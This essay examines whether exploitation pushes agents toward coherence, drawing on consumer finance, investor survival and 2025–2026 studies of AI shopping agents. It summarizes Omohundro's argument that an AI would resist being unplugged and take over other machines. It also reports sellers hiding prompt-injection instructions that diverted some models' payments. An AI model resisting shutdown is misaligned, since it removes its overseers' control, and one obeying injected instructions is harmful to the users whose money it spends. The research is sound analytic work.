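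Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. These travellers were lucky, though they look wise. Alchian thinks firms survive in much the same way, by making a profit, whatever their managers intended. Those that make losses disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so a mistake that every firm makes can last.

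Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm that doesn't behave roughly as if it were maximizing its returns will lose resources and can continue only with money from outside. He similarly argued, as *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) summarizes, that irrational traders will keep losing money until they can no longer affect prices.

### Shoppers don't go out of business

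Alchian remarks in a footnote that everything he says about profits applies equally to consumers. That is hard to accept for selection, because nothing like a firm's profit determines whether a shopper stays in the market. She earns her wages elsewhere and receives them every month, however badly she spent the last ones. A bank that loses $50 on every account will close, but a customer who pays $50 too much for an account has $50 less to spend on other things.

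The losses are also small next to most incomes. Full-price gym members lost an average of $614 over a whole membership, which is about 1.5 percent of one year's income for someone earning $40,000. The $367 a year that the American cardholders paid in fees and extra interest would be less than 1 percent of the same income. Such sums matter more to a poorer household, but they would force few people to stop shopping.

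Losing money can even give customers more influence over what firms offer. In the bank example where half the customers are naive, a naive customer brings in $75 and a sophisticated one only $25, so banks will design their accounts to attract naive customers. Banks face much stronger selection pressure than their customers do. A bank that charges the full $50 up front loses its customers to rivals that charge $25 up front, and it has to copy them or close. Competition can therefore drive out firms that refuse to exploit a mistake without driving out the customers who make it.

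### Keeping the customer able to pay

A seller who profits repeatedly from the same customer has a reason not to ruin her. An Indiana payday lender earns about $53 each time a borrower renews a $373 loan. If she defaults, the lender loses as much as it earns from seven renewals. The lender earns the most from a borrower who can always pay the $53 fee on payday but never the full $426 she owes.

Subscription sellers also have to avoid making the customer notice the charge. At the service with the least attentive subscribers, someone who no longer wanted a $10 subscription would pay for another 21 months, or about $210. If the seller doubled the price and the larger charge made her check her statement and cancel, it would get only $20. A seller may therefore earn more by taking a little for years, unlike a dealer with a money pump, who takes all he can.

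This restraint has limits. A shop that sells a television warranty needs the customer to pay only once. Several lenders who share a borrower may together take more from her than one lender would, because each keeps all of its own fees but bears only part of the loss if she goes bankrupt.

### Newcomers replace the customers who learn

A hidden fee can last even if every customer eventually learns to avoid it. Suppose people keep a bank account for 20 years and take five years to learn about the fee. If the same number of people open accounts every year, a quarter of all customers are naive at any time. In the earlier bank example, hiding the fee is profitable as long as more than 20 percent of customers are naive, so the fee would last. If people learned in three years, only 15 percent would be naive, and the banks would do better to advertise a low fee.

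Payday borrowers in Indiana roughly fit this pattern, since only the newest ones badly underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. Customers also become naive again when they forget what they learned or when a firm invents a new fee.

### Do mistaken investors lose their wealth?

Selection should be strongest in asset markets, because an investor's influence on prices depends on how much wealth she has to invest. Someone who picks bad stocks this year has less to invest next year, and so less influence on prices.

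Suppose two people start with $100 each and bet all their money on every toss of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. One knows this, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides her money between heads and tails according to the chances she believes in, as someone with logarithmic utility would. They then split the whole pool in proportion to what each bet on the winning side. On the first toss, the accurate bettor puts $60 on heads and the mistaken one puts $50. If the coin lands heads, they get $109 and $91. If it lands tails, they get $89 and $111.

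| Tosses (60 percent of them heads) | Mistaken bettor's share of the money |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 45 percent |
| 50 | 27 percent |
| 100 | 12 percent |
| 200 | 2 percent |

Her share is always ξ/(1 + ξ), where ξ is the probability her beliefs gave to the observed sequence of tosses, divided by that sequence's true probability. Kogan and colleagues derive the same formula for a stock market in which everyone has logarithmic utility and the two sides start equally rich.

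The mistaken bettor eventually loses almost everything, but it takes a long time. After ten tosses, she still has a 37 percent chance of being ahead. If each toss stands for a year in the stock market, she could be wrong all her life and still retire with a good part of her money. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a more realistic model. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs about economic growth can't survive forever, but at realistic parameter values selection is "excessively slow."

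Investors who underestimate risk may not lose money. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) study traders who misjudge how much returns vary. Those who think a stock is safer than it is buy more of it, so they can earn a higher average return than investors who judge the risk correctly and dislike it about as much.

Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise by 50 percent or fall by 25 percent each year. A cautious investor who knows these odds keeps half her money in the stock and half in cash. After one good year and one bad one, she is about 9 percent richer, while an overconfident investor with all his money in the stock is 12.5 percent richer. If they start with equal amounts and have ten good and ten bad years, he ends up with 57 percent of their combined wealth. He could also be too bold. If he borrowed without interest to hold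 twice his wealth in the stock, he would double his money in a good year, lose half in a bad one, and end up where he started.

The cautious investor reasonably accepts a smaller expected fortune in exchange for a safer life. But selection in markets depends on wealth, so here it favours the investor who misjudges the risk. De Long and colleagues find that such traders can come to own a high share of all wealth with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and spend more than cautious investors do.

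Their result assumes that these traders don't affect prices. Kogan and colleagues object that the traders may affect prices even when they have little wealth, and that this can make it harder for them to recover from losses.

### When accurate beliefs win

Once prices respond to everyone's trades, accurate investors do better only under strict conditions. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) first considers complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event. Survival in these markets depends only on people's patience and beliefs, not on how much they dislike risk. If everyone is equally patient, those who update their beliefs correctly and gave the truth some chance from the start have an advantage. Among these learners, those with fewer unknowns to estimate do better.

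Patience can matter more than accuracy, however. A coherent person who understands the economy perfectly may still run out of money because she prefers to spend it early, while a patient person who is slightly wrong about the economy stays in the market.

If markets are incomplete, people with accurate beliefs may not end up richer than equally patient people with inaccurate ones. Suppose a woman wrongly thinks she is about to lose her job. In a complete market, she would buy overpriced insurance against losing it, and the sellers would gain from her mistake. If nobody sells such insurance, she may save more instead, and end up richer than a colleague who judged the risk correctly. Blume and Easley show that attitudes to risk can affect who survives in incomplete markets, and that the selection argument then fails.

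Real markets are incomplete, especially consumer markets. Nobody can buy a security that pays out whenever a gym member stays at home, so no trader can profit by betting against her forecast of how often she will go. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* adds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor whose beliefs stay badly wrong dominate the market.

### Losing wealth but still moving prices

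Friedman also assumed that traders who lose their wealth lose their influence. Kogan and colleagues show that such traders can keep their influence. In their simplest example, a stock pays between 0 and 1, and a bond pays 1 for certain. If everyone is an ordinary investor with logarithmic utility, the stock costs half as much as the bond.

Now a trader enters the market and spends most of his money on claims that pay only if the stock does terribly. The economy produces so little in those cases that he can buy most of it with very little wealth. Everyone else would then have almost nothing to live on if the stock did terribly, so they value the bond much more highly. The stock falls to about a quarter of the bond's price, half of what it was without him, even though his share of total wealth can be as small as one likes.

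This trader only has odd tastes, but mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect. In the full model, a pessimist with logarithmic utility is almost certain to lose nearly all her wealth over a long period, yet the stock price is likely to stay far below what investors with accurate beliefs would pay. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later found that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much her share of consumption fluctuates, not on how large it is.

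Accurate investors may also hesitate to bet against mistaken ones. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) points out that someone who buys an underpriced stock takes the risk that other people's mistakes will push it down further. If she might have to sell before the price recovers, she will buy less, and the wrong price can last.

### What happened in Taiwan

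*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999. Trading cost individuals 3.8 percentage points of return a year on their combined portfolio, while institutions gained 1.5 points. The individuals' losses came to 2.2 percent of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or 2.8 percent of all personal income, nearly as much as people there spent on clothes and shoes. Almost all of the losses came from aggressive orders, which investors place to trade at once instead of waiting for a better price. Foreign institutions made half of the institutional profits, according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*.

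At 3.8 points a year, a portfolio that nobody adds to would shrink to half the size of an otherwise identical one in about 18 years. That is faster than in the coin example, if a toss stands for a year. But Taiwanese investors also had wages. A household that saves 5 percent of its income can lose 2.8 percent of it on the stock market every year and still have more to invest each time. (People who actually traded must have lost more than 2.8 percent on average, because the figure also counts the incomes of people who never did.)

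Losses should drive out day traders, who buy and sell the same stock within a day, sooner than other investors. In *The cross-section of speculator skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) ranked Taiwan's day traders by their returns in one year and followed them into the next. The top 500 went on to earn 0.38 percent a day after fees, and the bottom group lost 0.29 percent a day. Results this persistent can't be mere luck, so a trader's past losses helped predict her future ones. Fewer than 1 percent of day traders could reliably make money after fees.

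Some economists argue that it makes sense for people to trade at a loss for a while to find out whether they are good at it, since the few who are can earn a lot. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020) finds some support for this, because unprofitable day traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones. But traders with a history of losses accounted for 74 percent of all day trading, which is hard to explain if they were only testing their ability. An earlier draft, *Do Day Traders Rationally Learn About Their Ability?* (2010), reports that day traders as a group lost money after costs in each of the 15 years it covers. Some losing traders may have thought the fun was worth the money.

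Selection therefore worked on individual traders, because losses made them more likely to quit, but it didn't make day traders profitable as a group. New people replaced some of those who quit, but newcomers can't easily account for most of the trading, because they have little or no history of losses.

The traders who carried on must also have had money to lose. Someone who lost 0.29 percent of her savings every trading day would have half left after about 240 trading days, roughly a year. To keep going much longer, she would have to risk only a small part of her savings or top them up from her salary.

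## Does the threat of exploitation push an AI system toward coherence?

Taiwan's losing day traders could quit, but they couldn't change whatever made them trade badly. Developers can retrain an AI system, and a sufficiently advanced one might modify itself. Some researchers have therefore argued that such a system will remove any inconsistency that others could exploit and become coherent, even though human shoppers don't.

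### The argument in three versions

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was an early source of the argument. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claims that self-improvement turns AI systems into the kind of agent that microeconomics describes. In a follow-up paper, Omohundro (2008) lists several "drives" he expects these systems to have, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. The steps of the argument are easiest to follow in his ten-minute lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

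He starts from the claim that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. By exploitation he means that the agent loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. Other agents have a reason to look for such weaknesses, so he thinks that trade and natural selection push everyone towards rationality. But these pressures affect only behaviour that a competitor is already exploiting. A system that can examine itself will also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and remove every one it finds, "if it is not too expensive," so that in the limit it maximizes expected utility.

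Omohundro finds some of the consequences disturbing. He argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while it is off, and that it would also try to take over other machines unless its designers were very careful.

Consumer markets provide evidence about the middle part of this argument. Sellers do look for people's mistakes, as Omohundro expects, but shoppers show few signs of becoming more rational as a result. He relies more on the system's own foresight, though, and shoppers' behavior is weaker evidence about that.

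An incoherent agent can waste resources even when nobody exploits it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30, and nobody gains from the 29 avoidable deaths. To avoid this waste, he has to act as if a life had one consistent price in dollars, even if he would never say the number aloud.

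Yudkowsky also gives a money pump based on the Allais paradox, an inconsistency in how people choose under risk. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most would also rather have a 45 percent chance of $5 million than a 50 percent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the same as the first with a coin toss beforehand, where heads means no prize. Suppose a switch determines which prize a woman will play for, and it starts at $1 million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to $5 million. If the coin lands tails, she faces the first choice, so she pays another penny to move it back.

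She would refuse the first offer if she knew the second was coming. Since nobody offers people such a switch, she could keep these preferences all her life without losing a penny.

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that a powerful AI will still look coherent to humans if they can't spot its mistakes. If he is right, humans couldn't exploit those mistakes either, though another AI system might.

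Grace (2021) makes a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that the possibility of loss gives an agent an incentive to become coherent, but that an incentive doesn't always change anything. It can influence the agent itself or whoever makes the agent, or it can give more coherent agents a competitive edge.

Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than the original price and still can't go to the morning classes. The assistant aims to get the user a better membership and to save the user money, but it weighs these aims differently in each comparison.

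Grace expects that an agent that removes such conflicts will usually pursue much the same goals as before, with less waste. Similarly, a company that kept rotating between three chief executives with different plans would get more done if it settled on one. She doesn't claim to know how strong the incentive is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she says computers have quickly managed some things that took evolution about that long.

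### Avoiding losses without maximizing anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that we can't infer anything about how a system will behave from its coherence alone. As Grace explains his argument, even a creature that only twitches on the ground is maximizing expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. In the same way, the woman who paid three dollars to get her own printer back was acting coherently if she wanted to spend an afternoon swapping printers.

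Grace replies that the agent's actual wants matter. If the woman just wants a good printer and her money, she has a reason to change, even if an observer could make up a story to excuse her choices.

In a discussion below Grace's essay, Shah largely agreed with her. He had meant to criticize the step from "this system is superintelligent" to "this system has goals", which he thought no theorem supported. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cared about anything, and he could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't. But he accepted that a system that starts with weak goals has some reason to pursue them more consistently. Neither he nor Grace knew how strong that reason was.

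In the same discussion, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that anyone knows what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to a character's health points in a video game. Health points might help a doctor decide which patient to treat first, but they wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver, because a liver has no such quantity inside it. Ngo thinks utility may be equally unhelpful for understanding how an AI system works inside.

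The mathematical argument also has a gap. An agent can have goals and avoid every sure loss without maximizing expected utility, because it may be unable to rank some of its options. Suppose a woman can't choose between a job in Paris and a job near her parents, and still couldn't choose if the Paris job paid an extra $100 a year. She isn't indifferent between the jobs, because then the extra $100 would make her prefer Paris. Now suppose she has the Paris job with the extra $100. If someone offers her the job near her parents, she may accept, because she doesn't prefer the job she has. If he then offers her the Paris job without the extra $100, she may accept that too, which would leave her in her original job with $100 a year less.

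She can prevent this by following a rule of never accepting anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. The rule stops her from making the second swap, and it doesn't force her to act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the worse Paris job to the one near her parents. As long as her definite preferences don't run in a circle and she can foresee the offers, the rule protects her from any such scheme. Yet no utility function describes her, because a utility function ranks every pair of options and she leaves some pairs unranked.

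Gustafsson does have a money pump for people who can't rank their options, but it works only on those who don't follow such a rule. His money pumps for the other conditions of coherence assume a complete ranking, as does the theorem by Abraham Wald that Yudkowsky regards as the real proof. The threat of money pumps gives an agent a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but a weaker reason to rank all its options.

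### Who would do the pumping?

A money pump requires someone who knows the agent's preferences, owns the right goods and wants to cheat it. Such people may be rare, and anyone who wants an agent's money usually has easier ways to get it. A seller can hide a fee, lie, or take advantage of knowing more about the product than the buyer. Coherence doesn't prevent any of these, because a coherent buyer can still be wrong about the price of printer ink. A developer with a limited budget would save users more money by teaching the system such facts than by checking its preferences for cycles.

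Some incoherent agents do well in competition. Suppose a company's board has three directors who vote on which printer to buy. One cares only about speed, another about print quality and the third about compactness. By majority vote, the board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like the woman who judged printers by those three qualities. Companies have voted this way for a long time, and rivals haven't put them out of business by exploiting these circular preferences. Either the opportunity rarely comes up or voting has benefits that outweigh the risk.

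To become coherent, the woman with the circular preferences would also have to give up one of them. She could decide that A is best and C is worst, but she would then pay to exchange C for A, which by her present standards would make her worse off. AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, points out that an agent in her position might instead conclude that losing three dollars was fine, because she liked each of the three swaps when she made it.

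Yudkowsky can answer part of this by pointing out that an agent that goes in circles wastes time even if nobody profits from it. The agent therefore has a reason to fix the circles it runs into in ordinary life, but not those that only a clever enemy could find.

### Five conditions for exploitation to produce coherence

AI Impacts lists four conditions under which the risk of loss would lead an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect its inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth acting on, the agent must respond by becoming coherent, and it must be able to alter its preferences. The list omits the possibility that the exploiter changes tactics, and it only briefly covers the case where someone else corrects the agent's inconsistency.

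The consumer evidence suggests a longer list. The five conditions below are inferred from that evidence, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Condition | People who meet it | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| The loss reaches someone who can change the agent | A cardholder who pays her own late fees | An investor whose adviser picks a costly fund |
| That person notices the loss and traces it to the inconsistency | Participants in a laboratory money pump | A subscriber who has forgotten the subscription |
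| The repair costs less than the loss | A cardholder who can set up automatic payment for free | Someone whose inconsistent prices for bets cost her a few cents |
| Coherence is a cheaper repair than refusing the trade or patching one case | Laboratory participants, who can't refuse the trades | Someone who ignores strangers with offers |
| The exploiter doesn't adapt faster than the agent | Laboratory participants, who face the same trick each time | Bank customers who learn about one fee and then meet another |

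Participants in the money-pump experiments met all five conditions, and they quickly stopped contradicting themselves. Consumers usually fail to meet at least one. The cardholder who sets up automatic payment meets the first three, but she solves her problem without becoming more consistent.

An AI shopping agent is a language-model system that compares products and chooses or buys them for a user. The developer can change the agent, the user pays for what it buys, and the seller designs the offers.

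Inconsistencies are much cheaper to repair in software than in people, because one repair fixes every copy. Suppose an inconsistency costs each of ten million users $5 a year. Saving $5 wouldn't justify a human shopper spending an afternoon trying to correct a bias, but together the users lose $50 million a year, so a $1 million repair to the software would pay for itself in about a week.

But the users can't make the repair, and the developer doesn't lose the $50 million. Suppose the developer charges $200 a year for the agent, and one user in 10,000 leaves because of the mistake. That is 1,000 users, so the developer loses $200,000 a year, and keeping those users would take five years to cover the cost of the repair. If sellers also pay the developer a commission, it may prefer to leave the mistake alone, like the financial advisers who keep quiet about large hidden fees.

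A rival developer could win those users by building a better agent and advertising the difference. This should work if users can't correct the old agent themselves. But if one line of instructions, such as "never accept a gym upgrade", solves the problem, users who hear the rival's warning can add that line and keep the old agent. The rival then gains nothing from educating them, like the honest bank that explained how to avoid the overdraft fee.

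Developers are much better placed than shoppers to trace a loss to its cause. They can offer the agent the same two gym memberships a thousand times, varying the order or wording, and see whether its choice changes. They can also run money pumps on it during testing and train it on the results, which would recreate the conditions that worked in the laboratory.

They may still not know what the user wanted. Their records show that she ended up with an evening membership for $6, and some people would be happy with that. The user sees a $6 charge and may never learn that she could have paid $5. Of the three parties, the seller probably understands the mistake best but has no reason to report it.

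Complete coherence takes a lot of computation, even for software. An agent choosing from 20 optional items faces more than a million possible baskets and needs a single consistent ranking of them all. It could simplify the task by giving each item a fixed value and adding up the values, but then it would value ink the same whether or not the user had a printer.

A developer who hears about the gym problem will probably look for a smaller fix, such as requiring the user's approval for upgrades, setting a spending limit or blocking that seller. Crude rules can be effective. If the woman with the printers had refused to buy back anything she had just sold, the dealer would have had to stop after two trades.

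Fixing exploits one at a time becomes less attractive as they multiply. If each fix costs $10,000 and making the agent coherent costs $1 million, coherence is cheaper only if the developer expects more than a hundred exploits. Omohundro's argument is strongest when many exploits are possible, because the need to protect a system against all of them is a reason to prefer a general repair. The strength of that reason depends on how many the system is expected to face.

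It is hard to predict whether sellers or developers would adapt faster. A seller could privately test thousands of offers on its own copy of the agent, then use the best one on every user at once. The developer could then fix every copy at once, but the seller might take so little from each user that the developer never finds a repair worthwhile, much as a subscription service can earn more from a charge that nobody notices.

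### How far can shoppers stand in for AI systems?

Software should be easier to correct than shoppers are, because developers can rerun a system's past decisions thousands of times and send a correction to millions of copies overnight. A system that could modify itself wouldn't need to wait for a developer, and it might act on a danger it had only read about, as some people did after experimenters described a money pump to them.

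Many of the mistakes in consumer markets, however, are false beliefs that a coherent agent could hold. If a customer never corrects such a belief, that is evidence about how people learn facts, but it doesn't show whether exploitation removes inconsistent preferences. Preference reversals would be a better test, but people lose so little from them that we shouldn't expect much pressure to correct them.

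Experienced payday borrowers may be the most useful comparison. Their present bias is an inconsistency that costs them money, and they still have it even though they seem to know about it. Knowing about an inconsistency probably doesn't enable a person to remove it. A developer may be able to remove one from software, which is a reason to expect a different result for AI systems.

In another respect, an AI agent's mistakes are harder to correct than a shopper's. A shopper who overpays has less money afterwards, so she at least has a motive to find out why. When an AI agent overpays, the user loses money, and the developer may not hear about the problem and so won't know to retrain the agent.

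Even a developer who knows and cares about users' losses may not aim for coherence. AI Impacts notes that outsiders with power over an agent may mainly want it to share their preferences. Grace gives the example of an AI system that pays $15 for a red ball because it is Tuesday, although its owner has just refused to pay $13. The system may be coherent if it always values red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner will still want to change it. Conversely, a developer might train an agent to copy the choices of someone whose preferences run in a circle, and a faithful copy would have the same preferences.

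Consumer markets show that exploitation doesn't always make an agent coherent. Lenders have profited from present-biased borrowers for years, and the borrowers are still present-biased. This is consistent with Grace's claim that exploitation creates some pressure toward coherence, and laboratory money-pump experiments support her claim, at least for people who can't refuse the trades.

The record also contains little evidence about pressure from sources other than exploitation. Training a system to finish its tasks without wasting time or money may make it more consistent even if every seller is honest. A system that checked its own plans for waste could also become more consistent.

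## Are AI shopping agents exploited, and do their biases last?

AI shopping agents are too new for sellers to have profited from them for years, as lenders have from payday borrowers. But since 2025, researchers have tested language models in simulated shops to see what they buy and how easily sellers can sway them.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models in a mock web shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for products such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Each model received a screenshot and had to choose a good product for a typical person. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

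In the simplest test, models chose among eight identical products, one of them 1 percent cheaper than the rest. Of the three newer models, GPT-4.1 bought a more expensive one 9 percent of the time, and the other two almost never did. Among older models, GPT-4o made this mistake 26 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made it 64 percent. On a $20 lamp, the mistake costs 20 cents. When the discount was 10 percent, the three newer models hardly ever missed it.

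Newer models didn't always choose better, though. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 passed it over 29 percent of the time, compared with only 7 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. In their required explanations, some models treated all eight products as identical. Others mentioned the lower price but attributed it to a display error, or preferred the "standard" price.

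### A bias that survived instructions but not an update

Allouah and colleagues then shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and badges hundreds of times to measure what influenced each model's choices.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns it favoured | Second and third | First | Third and fourth |
| Price rise offset by moving to the top row | 113 percent | 91 percent | 17 percent |
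| Price rise offset by an "Overall Pick" badge | 92 percent | 65 percent | 138 percent |
| Price cut needed to offset a "Sponsored" label | 8 percent | 14 percent | 11 percent |

The price figures come from a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U and the chance of choosing product j is

exp(U_j) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

Claude Sonnet 4's score for a product rises by 1.224 if the product is in the top row and falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of its price. A seller who moves up to the top row can therefore multiply the price by e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.13, without losing sales. For example, the model is as likely to buy a stapler for $42.50 in the top row as the same stapler for $20 directly below it. The experiment rarely changed a price that much, so the exact figure is an extrapolation, but the effect is clearly large. If all eight products were identical,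 the model would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27 percent.

A shopper could defend a preference for the top row, because shops often put their better products there, but a preference for the third column is harder to defend. An agent that buys whichever of two staplers is in the third column is incoherent in the same way as the bank customer whose choice depends on where the page mentions the overdraft charge.

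Telling the models to ignore position had no measurable effect on the bias in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened it in Gemini. The models also still favoured certain positions when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. But when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the model went from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. After the same update, one fitness watch's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points, although neither the watch nor its rivals had changed.

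The model still favored some positions after the update, and nothing suggests that Google changed it because sellers had been exploiting the old bias. But a seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have had to start again. Frequent updates may protect users a little by making what sellers have learned about an agent out of date.

Users can do more by saying what they want. When the models were told to ignore position and put price first, a 10 percent price cut raised the odds of a sale by 81 to 165 percent, depending on the model. The "Overall Pick" badge lost most of its effect, though some position bias remained.

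### What is a sentence worth to a seller?

Sellers can't always choose where a product appears on the page, but they write its description. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to improve one product's title without inventing any features. On average, the new title raised that product's share of sales by 3 to 6 percentage points. Most new titles made no clear difference, but about a quarter produced large gains. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, one mouse pad gained 22 points from a shorter title that added "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front. The same title gained 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect with Gemini.

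Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used price to measure how strong such an influence is. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Counting sales at equal prices can't show the strength of the influence once an agent picks the product nearly every time. Across 113,472 trials, they swapped the order of the products and which one carried the sentence, so that neither could distort the result.

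With GPT-4o choosing headphones, six of the additions won at least 95 percent of sales at equal prices, so they looked about equally strong. But the premium that the model would bear for them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Three of the models they tested almost never bought the dearer of two otherwise identical products at a 10 percent premium, which makes them easier to compare:

| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
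|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 percent | None | None |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 percent | 1.8 percent | 13.4 percent |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4 percent | 8.0 percent | 15.1 percent |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 percent | 1.6 percent | 14.0 percent |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3 percent | 7.6 percent | None |

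Buecheler and colleagues caution that influence isn't proof of bias. Someone who learns that 100,000 people bought a pair of headphones may sensibly pay more for them if she believes the claim. GPT-4o also seems to have taken the content of the sentences into account, since "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent on headphones but only about 2 percent on a coffee machine.

The last row is different because the rival product carried the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it," which states the same fact. A buyer who cares only about the facts shouldn't pay extra for more positive wording, but GPT-4o would pay $122 for the headphones with that wording when the other pair cost $100. Llama would pay nothing extra. This is the best evidence in the study that a seller can profit from a model's inconsistency as well as from its beliefs.

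These premiums are rough estimates, because each product category had only six pairs of products and rewording the task moved the larger premiums by up to about 8 points. They also depend on how sensitive a model is to price in general. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of the favoured products at more than twice the price, but it seems to be largely insensitive to price. It also bought the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time when their prices differed by 10 percent.

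Sellers can also use such sentences to sell a worse product. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a shopper's requirements, one product that met them all and several that each missed one. They added a claim such as "Flash Sale: 90% OFF" to one of the worse products. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini Pro often switched to it, although they could identify the best product. Tang and colleagues count every such switch as an error, which seems too strict for the flash sale, because a shopper might give up her favourite brand for 90 percent off.

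### Taking the first offer

Agents may also do badly because they stop looking too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wanted flautas at a restaurant with live music, for example, her agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents questions, received offers and paid for one.

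The first offer won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third almost never won. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. A restaurant could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by cooking better food or charging less.

Software loses almost nothing by waiting for two more offers, so it has less reason to accept the first acceptable one than a busy person may have. A hasty choice in this market could also lose the customer money. A customer valued a suitable meal at twice its average price and an unsuitable one at nothing. If flautas cost $11 on average and she wanted live music, paying $10 for them at a restaurant that had it left her $12 better off, while paying the same at one that didn't left her $10 worse off.

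The agents chose worse when they were given longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three restaurants to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable restaurants and then accepted whichever answered first. They ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible, so it might have done better with more.

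The same market also included dishonest sellers. Some restaurants claimed awards they hadn't won, made up reviews or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions, which is called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two smaller open models didn't, and they often sent all their payments to the restaurants that had hidden instructions.

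Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive and also one of the quickest to accept an offer. Resisting one kind of exploitation evidently doesn't protect a model from the others. A bias in one setting also doesn't always appear in another. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured certain positions on a shop page, showed almost no preference among three identical restaurants in a list of search results.

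### Do language models have a single set of preferences?

Three studies from 2026 test coherence more directly, by checking whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Their findings conflict, partly because the studies examined different things.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, in that they almost never preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But moving an investment to another place on the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a plainly worse third investment to a pair could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other.

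Such shifts change the choice itself only when two options are nearly tied. Rival products often are, because competition pushes their prices and quality closer together. A seller could add a clearly inferior product to its range to sway close decisions in its favor.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more serious contradictions. They asked seven open models, many times over, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. If a model had one ranking and only random noise disturbed its answers, then whenever it picked A over B and B over C at least half the time, it would have to satisfy

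p(A over C) ≥ the larger of p(A over B) and p(B over C)

For example, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

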